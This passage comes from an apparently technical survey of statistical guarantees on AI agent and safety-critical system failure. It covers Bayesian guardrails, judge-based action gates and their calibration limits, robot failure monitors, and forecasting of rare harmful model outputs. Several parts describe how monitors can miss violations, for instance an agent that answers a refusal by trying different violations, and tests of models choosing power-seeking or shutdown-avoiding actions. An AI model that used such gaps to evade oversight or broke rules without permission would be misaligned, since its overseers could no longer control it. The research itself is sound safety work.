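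The method can record a run as safe when it would eventually fail, but it never records a failure that did not happen. Daca and colleagues prove that the expected share of runs recorded as failures is at most δ below F(∞), which is enough for a bound like the vendor's. Suppose 332 independent runs all end in apparently closed sets without a failure, with δ = 0.001. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that F(∞) is at most 1%, because the expected share of recorded failures is below 0.9% and the missed ones add at most 0.1%. Without the structural assumption, 299 clean deployments supported the same limit only on F(100).

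Daca and colleagues tested the method on standard models of communication protocols and fault-tolerant systems. On one model with about 1.7 quadrillion states, it finished in 31 seconds, while an exact numerical method timed out. It timed out on a chain of only 39 states designed to produce many false candidates, though the numerical method finished in two seconds.

No record can establish $p_{\min}$, just as none can show that a hazard is exactly zero. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate this with a coin that has only ever landed tails. They conclude that such guarantees are impossible in general without a list of the possible transitions or a lower limit on their probabilities. The limit has to come from the design, which Daca and colleagues consider a light requirement because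 one can often read the smallest probability off a written model without working out all its states.

This assumption is demanding for AI agents because a language model normally gives every possible next word some probability above zero, and many of these probabilities are minute. If $p_{\min}$ is one in a million, the number of visits needed rises from 500 to about 4.6 million. More basically, if every state in a finite chain has some path to failure, however unlikely, failure is certain in the long run. A safe closed set exists only if something makes failure impossible once the chain enters it. For the inbox agent, this would again have to be something outside the language model, such as the approval program.

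The chain must also be finite. An agent whose conversation history grows every day never returns to the same state. *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (2024) points out that in an infinite chain a simulated run may reach neither the target nor a state that cannot lead to the target, so the simulation may never end. Clearing the history every morning would help keep the agent's number of states finite, provided that incoming mail also comes from a source with fixed probabilities.

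### Discounting later harm

In many problems of automatic control, designers give future costs less weight than present ones. At each step t, the cost $c_t$ is between 0 and 1, and the designer multiplies it by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, require that the discounted total stay within a budget d with high probability:

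$$P\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t \le d\Big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The sum runs over all future time, but a finite test can settle it. Even if every step after the first H costs the maximum of 1, these steps add only

$$\sum_{t=H}^{\infty}\gamma^t = \frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

To keep this tail below an allowance α, Lu and Yi choose

$$H = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\big(1/((1-\gamma)\alpha)\big)}{1-\gamma} \right\rceil.$$

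For γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, the horizon is ln(10,000)/0.01 = 921.03, rounded up to 922 steps, and the discounted cost of all later steps is at most 0.0095. The tester checks whether the first 922 steps cost at most d − α, where d is the budget. If they do, the total stays within d whatever happens afterwards. Lu and Yi also round each step's cost up and the budget down, which leaves only finitely many budget levels to track. The rounding can make a safe system fail the test but cannot make an unsafe one pass. The probability of ever exceeding the budget is therefore at most the probability of failing the finite test.

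The bound needs no assumption about the agent's behaviour after step 922, because discounting limits how much that behaviour can add to the total cost. For the same reason, the bound does little to rule out later failures. Suppose each day is a step, with a cost of 1 if the inbox agent deletes mail without permission, and the budget is d = 0.05. An agent that behaves perfectly for 922 days and then breaks the rule every day has a total discounted cost of about 0.0095. It satisfies the constraint with certainty, although F(∞) is 100%. A single failure exceeds the budget only if it happens in the first 299 days.

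Setting the budget to zero would turn the constraint into a bound on ever failing, since any failure has a positive cost. But the finite test would then reject every system, because it would require the cost of the first 922 steps to stay below −0.01.

Discounting does answer a real question if deployments end at random. Suppose the owner retires the agent with probability 1% after each day, whatever the agent has done. The probability that it is still in use t days later is then 0.99^t, the same as the discount. An agent with a constant hazard of 0.0001 fails before retirement with probability

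$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t\,(0.9999)^t\,(0.0001) \approx 0.99\%.$$

This would satisfy the vendor's 1%, although the agent would certainly fail if nobody ever retired it. Whether the reading is fair depends on how long people keep their agents, which the vendor can check. If the discount factor only expresses how much the designer cares about later harm, no record can show it is wrong.

A tester can fully check the bound on discounted cost with finite runs. If 299 independent runs of 922 steps all stay within the reduced budget, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of runs exceed the full budget. Lu and Yi go further and learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from sampled data. They assume that the system's transition probabilities stay fixed and that the learner can sample any action in any state. In a simulated electricity grid with a battery, the policy had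 to keep the probability of excessive line overload at or below 15%. With 5,000 samples for each combination of state and action, their method chose the best allowed policy in all 60 trials.

### A list of theories that includes the truth

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail, a program that refuses an AI system's proposed action if the risk of harm may be too high. Since nobody knows the true risk, the guardrail uses a list of theories about the world, each giving probabilities for observations and for harm. It starts with a prior weight for each theory and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The list may be infinite as long as it is countable, and observations may depend on earlier ones. The crucial assumption is that the true theory is on the list with a prior weight w above zero.

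The true theory can lose weight through bad luck, but it is unlikely to lose much. To see why, consider the reciprocal of its weight. Let p\* be the true theory's probabilities for the next observation z, and let $p_j$ and $w_j$ be the probabilities and weights of all the theories, including the true one. By Bayes' rule, the truth's new weight w′ is w p\*(z) divided by the weighted average $\sum_j w_j p_j(z)$. Averaging 1/w′ over the observations that can actually occur gives

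$$E\Big[\frac{1}{w'}\Big] = \sum_z p^*(z)\,\frac{\sum_j w_j p_j(z)}{w\,p^*(z)} \le \frac{1}{w},$$

because p\*(z) cancels and the remaining probabilities add up to at most 1. The reciprocal therefore never rises on average. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale.

By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative supermartingale has probability at most 1/K of ever reaching K times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a stock whose price does not rise on average. Suppose someone buys a share and sells it if the price ever reaches K times what they paid. If the price reached that level with probability above 1/K, the plan would make money on average, which is impossible with such a stock. Taking K = 1/δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the truth's weight never falls below δw.

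The inequality is useful here because its bound covers all times at once. Markov's inequality gives the same limit for one moment chosen in advance, and extending it to all moments with a union bound would require error allowances that shrink over time. Many published methods for systems that involve both choice and chance collect samples, compute a confidence interval and collect more if the interval is too wide. Kueffner and colleagues show that most of these methods use the entire error allowance at every check, which invalidates their proofs because sampling stops once an interval is narrow enough. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals valid at all sample sizes at once. Their implementation needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best.

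Bengio and colleagues use the lower bound on the true theory's weight to bound the probability of harm. Their guardrail sorts the theories by weight and shortlists each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all heavier theories. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight is always at least δw. The combined weight is never above 1, so if α is below δw, the true theory stays on the shortlist at all times. As long as it does, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest probability given by any shortlisted theory.

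Suppose the theories are the five continuations of the inbox agent's hazard, each with a prior weight of 0.2, and take δ = 0.05 and α = 0.009, just below δw = 0.01. After 1,000 clean days the weights are still 0.2 each, because the theories make the same predictions for those days, so all five are on the shortlist. The bound for day 1,001 is the highest hazard any of them gives, which is 0.0001. Now suppose there is a sixth theory, that the agent will certainly fail on day 1,001. If its weight is similar to the others, it stays on the shortlist, the bound rises to 100%, and the guardrail stops the agent. If its weight is 0.1%, it drops off the shortlist and the bound returns to 0.0001, but the guarantee no longer covers the case in which the sixth theory is true.

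Even when the assumption holds, the bound applies to each action separately. "For all times" means that none of the limits is likely to be wrong, but small risks still add up over many actions. If the guardrail allows an action at step t only when the bound is at most $C_t$, then

$$F(\infty) \le \delta + \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} C_t,$$

so the thresholds must have a finite sum. The guardrail then becomes stricter over time and eventually refuses any kind of action to which a theory that stays on the shortlist assigns a fixed risk.

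Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a toy problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with random rewards, and an explosion ends the run if a reward is too high. The list contained all 1,024 possible reward patterns with equal weight, so it included the true one. For the guarantee to hold with δ = 0.05, α would have to be below about 0.00005. At very low values of α, the guardrail rejected almost every action. At high values, it rarely rejected any, the agent often died, and the bound usually understated the risk of dangerous actions.

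#### What if the truth is not on the list?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note that the web forum LessWrong's automatic filter rejected, argues that the bound guarantees nothing if the true theory has no prior weight. Confirming that it has some would require checking that the system's picture of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. The rejection does not affect the argument, and Bengio and colleagues themselves state the condition and list ways around it as an open problem. The note slightly overstates its case in saying that there is no fallback. Bengio and colleagues point out that when observations are independent and the true theory is missing, the weights concentrate on the theories closest to it. But a theory can be the closest in predicting everyday observations and still be badly wrong about rare harm, so this result does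 not restore the bound on harm.

One reply is to make the set of theories broad enough to contain everything. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a safety case for an AI system that only predicts, and they require the set to include a correct theory. They defend this requirement on the grounds that their theories can be computer programs of any length, with shorter programs favoured. Such programs can express every known scientific model. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), whose safety theorem also depends on the truth's prior weight, recommends a prior that covers all conceivable environments.

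Including a broader range of theories makes it more believable that the true one is among them, but it also makes the bound much weaker. If each extra bit of program length halves the prior weight, a true theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down starts with a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and α must be smaller still. A rival program that matches the truth on all past data but predicts disaster tomorrow might need only 50 more bits, which gives it 2⁻⁵⁰ of the truth's weight. Once the data have made the truth a leading theory, the rival's weight is far more than α, so the rival is on the shortlist and the bound is 100%. No amount of past data removes such rivals, because they differ from the truth only about the future. Bengio and colleagues list a version of this among their open problems, since simple theories that fit any amount of data may still treat harmless actions as harmful.

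The 2026 safety case partly concedes the criticism. Its main theorem measures danger by the Bayesian posterior (the predictions that follow from the prior and the data) instead of the true probabilities. The safety case treats whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards as a separate question that its theorems do not settle.

### What each assumption buys and what would refute it

| Assumption | What it supports | What would count against it |
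|---|---|---|
| The system is fault-free with probability P | F(∞) ≤ 1 − P | A single failure |
| The system is a finite Markov chain with a known $p_{\min}$ | F(∞) ≤ 1% with 95% confidence after 332 safe runs | A transition clearly rarer than $p_{\min}$, or too many runs leaving sets that seemed closed |
| Later harm counts for less, at a fixed rate | A limit on discounted cost, from runs of finite length | Deployments that outlast the assumed rate of retirement, if that is what the rate represents |
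| The true theory is on the list with weight w | A limit on the risk of each action, at all times at once | A model outside the list that predicts the record far better than every theory on it |

Ville's inequality also bounds the error rate of the last of these tests, provided the tester fixes the outside model before seeing the data. If the true theory is on the list, there is at most a 5% chance that the outside model ever assigns the record 20 times the probability that the true theory does. So if the outside model beats every theory on the list by that factor, the tester can reject the list with 95% confidence. As with fault-freeness, the record can refute the assumption that the true theory is on the list but cannot confirm it.

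For the inbox agent, the approval program offers the most realistic path to a claim about F(∞). People can check the program by reading it and proving it correct, and it would provide the safe closed set that the language model alone lacks. Each updated version needs its own value of P, and the old version's years without a failure no longer count directly.

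## Experiments with AI agents and robots

Researchers can restart an AI agent or a robot for every run, which gives them hundreds of comparable outcomes but no data beyond the length of a single run. To draw conclusions about longer runs, they have to work out how the chance of failure changes as a run goes on, and they disagree about this even for the best-studied agents.

### Does an agent's hazard fall during a task?

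METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives agents tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a skilled human needs, and records how often they succeed. It fits a curve of success rate against task length, and a model's "time horizon" is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The dispute concerns earlier curves, which were fitted to shorter tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less.

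Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, treated METR's curves as survival curves. Here the hazard is the chance of failing in the next minute of a task, measured in human working time, not the chance of failing in the next episode. If this hazard is constant, success falls exponentially with task length and the time horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 50% of two-hour tasks completes 25% of four-hour tasks.

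A constant hazard also implies that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Humans fitted the theory less well, completing about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord gives the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but that figure halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, instead of squaring it. The correct prediction is 0.4%, so humans departed from a constant hazard by even more than Ord thought.

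Ord abandoned the constant hazard in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard model in survival analysis:

$$S(t) = \exp\{-(t/s)^k\}.$$

Here s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The fitted k was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Since k was significantly below 1 for every model, Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents' hazards probably fall as they work.

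METR uses a log-logistic curve, $S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^\beta)$, where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. The table compares the three curves for an agent with a two-hour horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 20-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 39 minutes | 104 seconds | 0.1% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 18 minutes | 6 seconds | 6% |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 30 minutes | 73 seconds | 9% |

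The curves agree at two hours but differ greatly far from that point. In the actual fits, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon was one twentieth as long as the log-logistic curve's, although the two fitted the data about equally well. Ord therefore calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

All three curves approach zero as tasks get longer, so under each of them an agent will eventually fail with probability 1. This is true even with k = 0.6, where the hazard keeps falling, because its running total, (t/s)^0.6, grows without limit.

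The curves may not carry over to other kinds of work either. Ord noted that nobody knew whether the pattern held outside METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary from 2026, argues that it does not hold well for research inside AI companies. It reports that between June and October, the length of internal research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

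### Two kinds of tasks behind one curve

Ord warned in a footnote to a 2025 paper that averaging over tasks could make the hazard appear to fall. Suppose half of the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a constant hazard of 10% per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 70% per hour.

| Length | Success, easy | Success, hard | Success, all tasks | Apparent hazard in the last hour | Two runs both succeed |
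|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 30% | 60% | 40% | 45% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 9% | 45% | 25% | 33% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 3% | 38% | 16% | 27% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 1% | 33% | 12% | 22% |

The apparent hazard falls from 40% to 12%, although the agent never becomes more reliable during any task. It falls quickly at first because the agent soon fails nearly all the hard tasks, then slowly because almost all the remaining successes are on easy tasks.

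Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem affects METR's curves in general. A suitable mixture of tasks with constant hazards can exactly reproduce any log-logistic curve with β of at most 1. If the hazard within each task follows a Weibull curve and tasks differ only in difficulty, the shape k can be any number from β upwards. A curve with β = 0.8 is therefore compatible with a falling hazard (k = 0.8), a constant one (k = 1) and a rising one (k = 2). More tasks would make the estimate of β more precise but would not narrow this range, so the curve does not identify the direction of the hazard.

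Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard falls over time. In the table, two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed 45% of the time, the same rate as for a single attempt at a two-hour task. The rates match because, with a constant hazard, getting through one hour twice is as likely as getting through two hours once. If instead all tasks of a given length were equally difficult and the hazard really fell as the table's overall success rates suggest, two attempts at a one-hour task would both succeed only 0.6² = 36% of the time, which is the success rate for a single task of about 3.4 hours.

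The general rule follows in one line. Suppose a task has difficulty Z, and the agent completes it with probability $\exp\{-Z(t/s)^k\}$. Two independent runs then both succeed with probability

$$\exp\{-2Z(t/s)^k\} = \exp\{-Z(2^{1/k}\,t/s)^k\}.$$

This is the chance that one run succeeds on a task $2^{1/k}$ times as long. The equality holds for every Z, so it also holds for the average over tasks. The distance between the one-run and two-run curves, measured in doublings of task length, is therefore 1/k. It is 1 if the hazard is constant, more than 1 if the hazard falls and less than 1 if the hazard rises. Zhao also shows, without assuming the Weibull form, that the distance is at least one doubling if the average hazard since the start of a task never increases as the task goes on.

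Zhao applied the test to METR's two public sets of run records, of 170 and 228 tasks, with 155 in common. In the main analyses, no model had a 95% interval for 1/k entirely above 1, so they provide no evidence that hazards fall within tasks. For all five leading models in the older set, the interval was entirely below 1, which suggests a rising hazard. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 121 minutes and an estimated 1/k of 0.27. With these values, two runs would both succeed half the time on tasks of about 100 minutes, compared with about 60 minutes if the hazard were constant.

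The results for the newer set are less clear. Nine of its ten leading models had intervals below 1 in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only tasks whose human times came from attempts instead of estimates. Zhao has not established why the results differ.

The test also relies on assumptions that the records cannot confirm:

- Runs of the same task are independent. If a faulty server makes several runs fail together, the hazard seems to rise. Zhao therefore repeated the test with pairs of runs from different batches, meaning groups of runs started at least an hour apart. All five leading models in the older set still had intervals below 1, as did three of the five in the newer set with enough such pairs. Correlation that spans batches could still produce this result, although it would have to be strong, at least 0.57 for the older set.
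- The mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and the choice of which tasks to run repeatedly does not disturb it.
- The average curve is log-logistic.
- A four-hour task behaves like a two-hour task that continues for another two hours. METR never observes the same task at two lengths. If longer tasks are harder per minute, the results look the same as if agents became less reliable while working.

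The last assumption matters most for interpreting the result. Zhao proposes cutting the same task off at several lengths and running each version repeatedly, which would distinguish between the two explanations. Until someone does this, the evidence undermines the claim that agents' hazards fall, but does not firmly establish that they rise. Zhao draws no conclusion about tasks longer than METR's.

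### A safety gate calibrated for twenty steps

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies gates that check an agent's actions before they take effect. A judge, usually another language model, scores how likely each proposed action is to break a rule, and the gate blocks actions whose score reaches a threshold. The aim is to keep the chance of a forbidden action getting through during an episode of H steps at or below δ.

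To set the threshold, the tester collects n known violations and has the judge score them. The threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is (n + 1)δ/H rounded down. A new violation that resembles the collected ones then has at most a δ/H chance of scoring below the threshold. By the union bound, the chance that any violation gets through in H steps is at most δ.

Ray checked this with an artificial judge and 20-step episodes. Scores for harmless actions were drawn from a bell curve, and scores for violations from the same curve shifted up by 2.5 standard deviations. The table's last column gives the chance that at least one of 20 independent violations gets through if the gate misses each with probability δ/20.

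| Target δ | Realised rate of unsafe episodes | 20 independent violations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98% | 1.00% |
| 2% | 1.94% | 1.98% |
| 5% | 4.86% | 4.88% |
| 10% | 9.51% | 9.54% |
| 20% | 18.2% | 18.2% |

The match confirms that the threshold rule works when its assumptions hold, and that the union bound is only slightly conservative at these risk levels. But Ray built the simulation to satisfy those assumptions, so the test cannot show whether a real judge's errors are independent, or whether the violations an agent attempts in use resemble the ones the tester collected. An agent that reacts to a refusal by trying something different could attempt violations unlike those in the tester's collection.

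The 5% result also applies only to 20 steps. The gate lets through 0.25% of violations, so if an agent attempted 1,000 independent violations, the chance that at least one would succeed is 92%. Holding the risk at 5% for 1,000 steps requires a miss rate of 0.005% per step. To set a usable threshold, the rule needs at least 399 known violations for 20 steps and 19,999 for 1,000 steps. With fewer, it blocks everything. Ray notes that a tester can avoid dividing the allowed risk by the number of steps by calibrating on whole episodes, but this requires comparable, full-length episodes.

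The shortage of examples was severe with real judges. Ray had 23 of them score 97 ordinary requests and 35 malicious goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and treated each request or goal as a single step. Ray used half the malicious goals for calibration and the other half for testing. At a target of 5%, the rule blocked everything with every judge. At 10%, the gate using Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, missed about 1% of the malicious goals but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests.

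Ray proves that a gate which can check a rule exactly will enforce it however long the agent runs, without calibration. For example, to enforce "send nothing after the user revokes access", the gate needs only a record of whether the user has revoked access. But a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients needs a judge to recognise personal information, so only the statistical guarantee for H steps is available. The inbox agent's approval program counts as an exact check as long as its record of approvals is accurate.

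### Scoring a robot's forecasts during an episode

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, use a sequential Brier score to evaluate the forecasts that a monitor makes at each step of a robot's episode. For each step t, the score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the final outcome, recorded as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The best forecast at step t is the true probability of success given everything that has happened so far.

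Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, call this probability a value function when the only reward is 1 for success, and have long estimated it with temporal-difference learning. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues apply the same method to calibration. Suppose the monitor forecasts an 80% chance of success when the robot grips a cup and 30% one step later, when the cup slips. Ordinary training moves both forecasts towards the final outcome, 0 or 1. Temporal-difference training moves the 80% towards 30%, and only the last forecast towards the outcome. This makes the forecasts depend less on luck in individual episodes.

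The experiments used vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Some tests ran in LIBERO, a set of ten long simulated tasks. Others used recordings of real robots: 532 runs of a WidowX arm on eight lifting tasks, and 60 runs of a Franka arm on each of 13 tasks. The researchers trained monitors on some tasks, tested them on others and averaged the results over 21 random splits. The table gives Brier scores on unseen tasks for one monitor design trained in both ways.

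| Robot model and setting | Ordinary training | Temporal-difference training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.255 | 0.218 |
| UniVLA, simulation | 0.162 | 0.100 |
| π₀, simulation | 0.172 | 0.097 |
| π₀-FAST, simulation | 0.148 | 0.163 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX arm | 0.213 | 0.153 |
| π₀-FAST, Franka arm | 0.288 | 0.215 |

Temporal-difference training improved the score in five of the six settings. Exactly half of the Franka runs succeeded, so a monitor that always forecast 50% would have scored 0.25 there. Ordinary training did worse than that, and temporal-difference training did only slightly better.

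A better Brier score also did not guarantee better failure detection. On the WidowX arm, an older monitor whose scores are not probabilities ranked a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one 83% of the time, compared with 73% for the best monitor trained by temporal differences.

All the monitors' scores improved as episodes went on, as expected with more information. To compare runs of different lengths, the researchers measured progress as a fraction of the episode. In LIBERO, an episode ends when the robot succeeds or runs out of time, so someone watching a live run could not know that it was, say, 90% complete. The WidowX and Franka recordings avoid this problem because every WidowX run has exactly 50 steps and all Franka runs of the same task have the same length.

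The forecasts extend only to the end of an episode, and Francis-Meretzki and colleagues make no claims about risk over many episodes. They also use the monitor to stop runs that are likely to fail. They set the alarm threshold so that, in a run that would succeed, the alarm stays silent throughout with a probability the user chooses, provided the new run resembles the calibration runs. This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures.

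### Bounds from simulated runs

Other roboticists bound the risk of failure directly, without a forecast. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024), the tester chooses a time horizon, runs a robot's control program many times in a simulator with random disturbances, and counts each complete run as one observation. The statistics are the same however long or complex the runs are. As with the inbox agents that reached day 100, 299 independent runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the risk of failure within the horizon is at most 1%.

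Vincent and colleagues also bound the average cost of a run and the cost of the worst runs. They demonstrated their methods on simulated walking and swimming robots and on a simulated hand that handles an egg of uncertain weight and friction.

They use the robot hand to show a mistake testers can make when choosing among several control programs. Suppose a tester tries ten programs, each with a true failure rate just above 1%. Each has a nearly 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, so the chance that at least one does is about 40%. If the tester then reports with "95% confidence" that this program's failure rate is below 1%, the claim is false much more often than 5% of the time. Dividing the 5% equally among the ten programs fixes this, but each program then needs 528 runs without a failure instead of 299.

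The bounds assume that the runs are independent and that the simulator exactly reproduces the disturbances the robot will meet. Vincent and colleagues calculate how the confidence falls if the simulator is wrong, and how to widen the bound to allow for a given error. For example, if the simulator may understate the risk of failure by one percentage point, a 1% bound becomes a 2% bound, and further simulated runs cannot reduce the extra point. Running the real robot instead avoids this problem but makes each observation more expensive. None of the bounds extend past the chosen horizon.

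In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to predict how a machine will move, instead of using an exact simulator. They then use 1,000 recorded runs to measure how far the predictions may be off at each step. This gives a region around each predicted position that should contain the true one. If none of the regions over K steps includes an unsafe position, the run counts as verified. They repeat this check for 2,000 starting positions and calculate a lower limit on the probability of staying safe for K steps. They also train the control program to make this limit as high as possible.

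In one test, a cart had to keep a pole balanced. The control programs from five earlier methods had no useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, while the new method's guarantee lasted for at least 50. With the settings that Ma and colleagues used, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is at most 83% even if all 2,000 starting positions pass, so the risk over the 50 steps could still be 17%. For much longer runs, they report only that unsafe behavior was rarely observed, and they do not extend the guarantee.

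### From a thousand queries to a large deployment

Companies usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but after release it may receive billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict from the small test how the model will behave at the larger scale. A language model gives varying answers to the same query, so a query that seems harmless in one test may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call the probability of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They calculate or estimate it for every test query, which gives them information even if the test contains no harmful answers.

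They then forecast how the largest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Suppose that 1% of queries have a probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and 0.1% have at least 10⁻³. The largest probability among 100 queries will then typically be near 10⁻⁴, and among 1,000 near 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk in size from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75, and the method assumes that it shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For 10,000 queries it is 2.25, which gives a probability of about 0.6%, and for 100,000 it is 1.69, or about 2%. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. In practice, the researchers fit a line through the ten riskiest test queries.

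The forecasts were tested on attempts to obtain dangerous chemical and biological information from Anthropic's Claude models. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk of the worst query among 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over all combinations of test and deployment size, it was that close 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so a minority of the forecasts must have been very far off.

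The method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries after a transformation. Underestimates matter for safety because they give false reassurance. In a separate test, a single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecast of the highest probability of choosing the bad action was off by an average of 5 percentage points across different instructions to the model, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

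Jones and colleagues could compare their worst-query forecasts with actual values for deployments of up to 90,000 queries. For the chance of at least one harmful answer, they tested forecasts for up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from their pool of 100,000. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, which would require only a little more extrapolation on their logarithmic scale, but they did not test this.

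Their forecasts extrapolate over the number of queries, not over time. Test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and their order does not matter, so the forecast is the same whether 90,000 queries arrive in an hour or over ten years. If each query is an episode, the hazard is constant and equal to the average elicitation probability, and the method estimates how soon a harmful answer is likely.

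Jones and colleagues say they did not study how the kinds of queries change over time, although attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model. They suggest refitting the forecast during deployment as new queries come in. This would help with gradual changes, but each new forecast would still assume that the next queries resemble the recent ones.

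## Operating records of critical software and driverless cars

Aircraft software and driverless cars have far longer operating records than researchers can collect in experiments. But the failures that matter most are also much rarer, and engineers keep changing the systems as the records grow.

### One failure in a billion hours

The FAA's guideline for catastrophic failures, about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, looks less extreme across a whole fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if a critical system just meets this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure from that system in 30 years. Each aircraft carries many such systems.

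In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester would expect to wait for a single failure. Their example system fails with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, so its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
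| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. Testing takes less time when a system receives few inputs and testers can run it much faster than real time. If the system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait is about 16 months. Flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't speed up their tests this way.

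IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, includes a table of the failure-free operation needed to qualify existing software for each of its four safety levels. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce it. For systems that operate continuously, the figures at 95% confidence are:

| Safety level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
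|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

These figures come from applying the rule of three to the strictest rate in each band. According to Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, all the world's civil jets together fly about 50 million hours a year, so they would take 60 years to fly 3 billion hours.

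Bishop also shows that real software is far more reliable than tests can demonstrate. Testing can typically support a failure rate of about 10⁻⁴ per hour. If each aircraft had 100 critical systems that failed catastrophically at that rate, there would be about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. Airliners actually have about 40 accidents a year from all causes.

The rules for aircraft software do not require a demonstrated failure rate. The industry's guidance, DO-178C, prescribes development and checking practices instead, on the grounds that no available method of estimating software reliability is trustworthy enough. Littlewood and Strigini object that this means demanding a very low failure probability and then certifying the software by a method that cannot show the demand has been met.

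### Diminishing returns from debugging

Testers normally fix the faults they find, so a program should become more reliable during testing. Littlewood and Strigini use failure data from a command and control system to illustrate how slowly this happens. After every tenth failure, they used a statistical model to estimate the mean time to the next failure.

| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
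|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Total testing grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. If the trend continued, making the mean time 100 times longer would take several thousand times as much testing.

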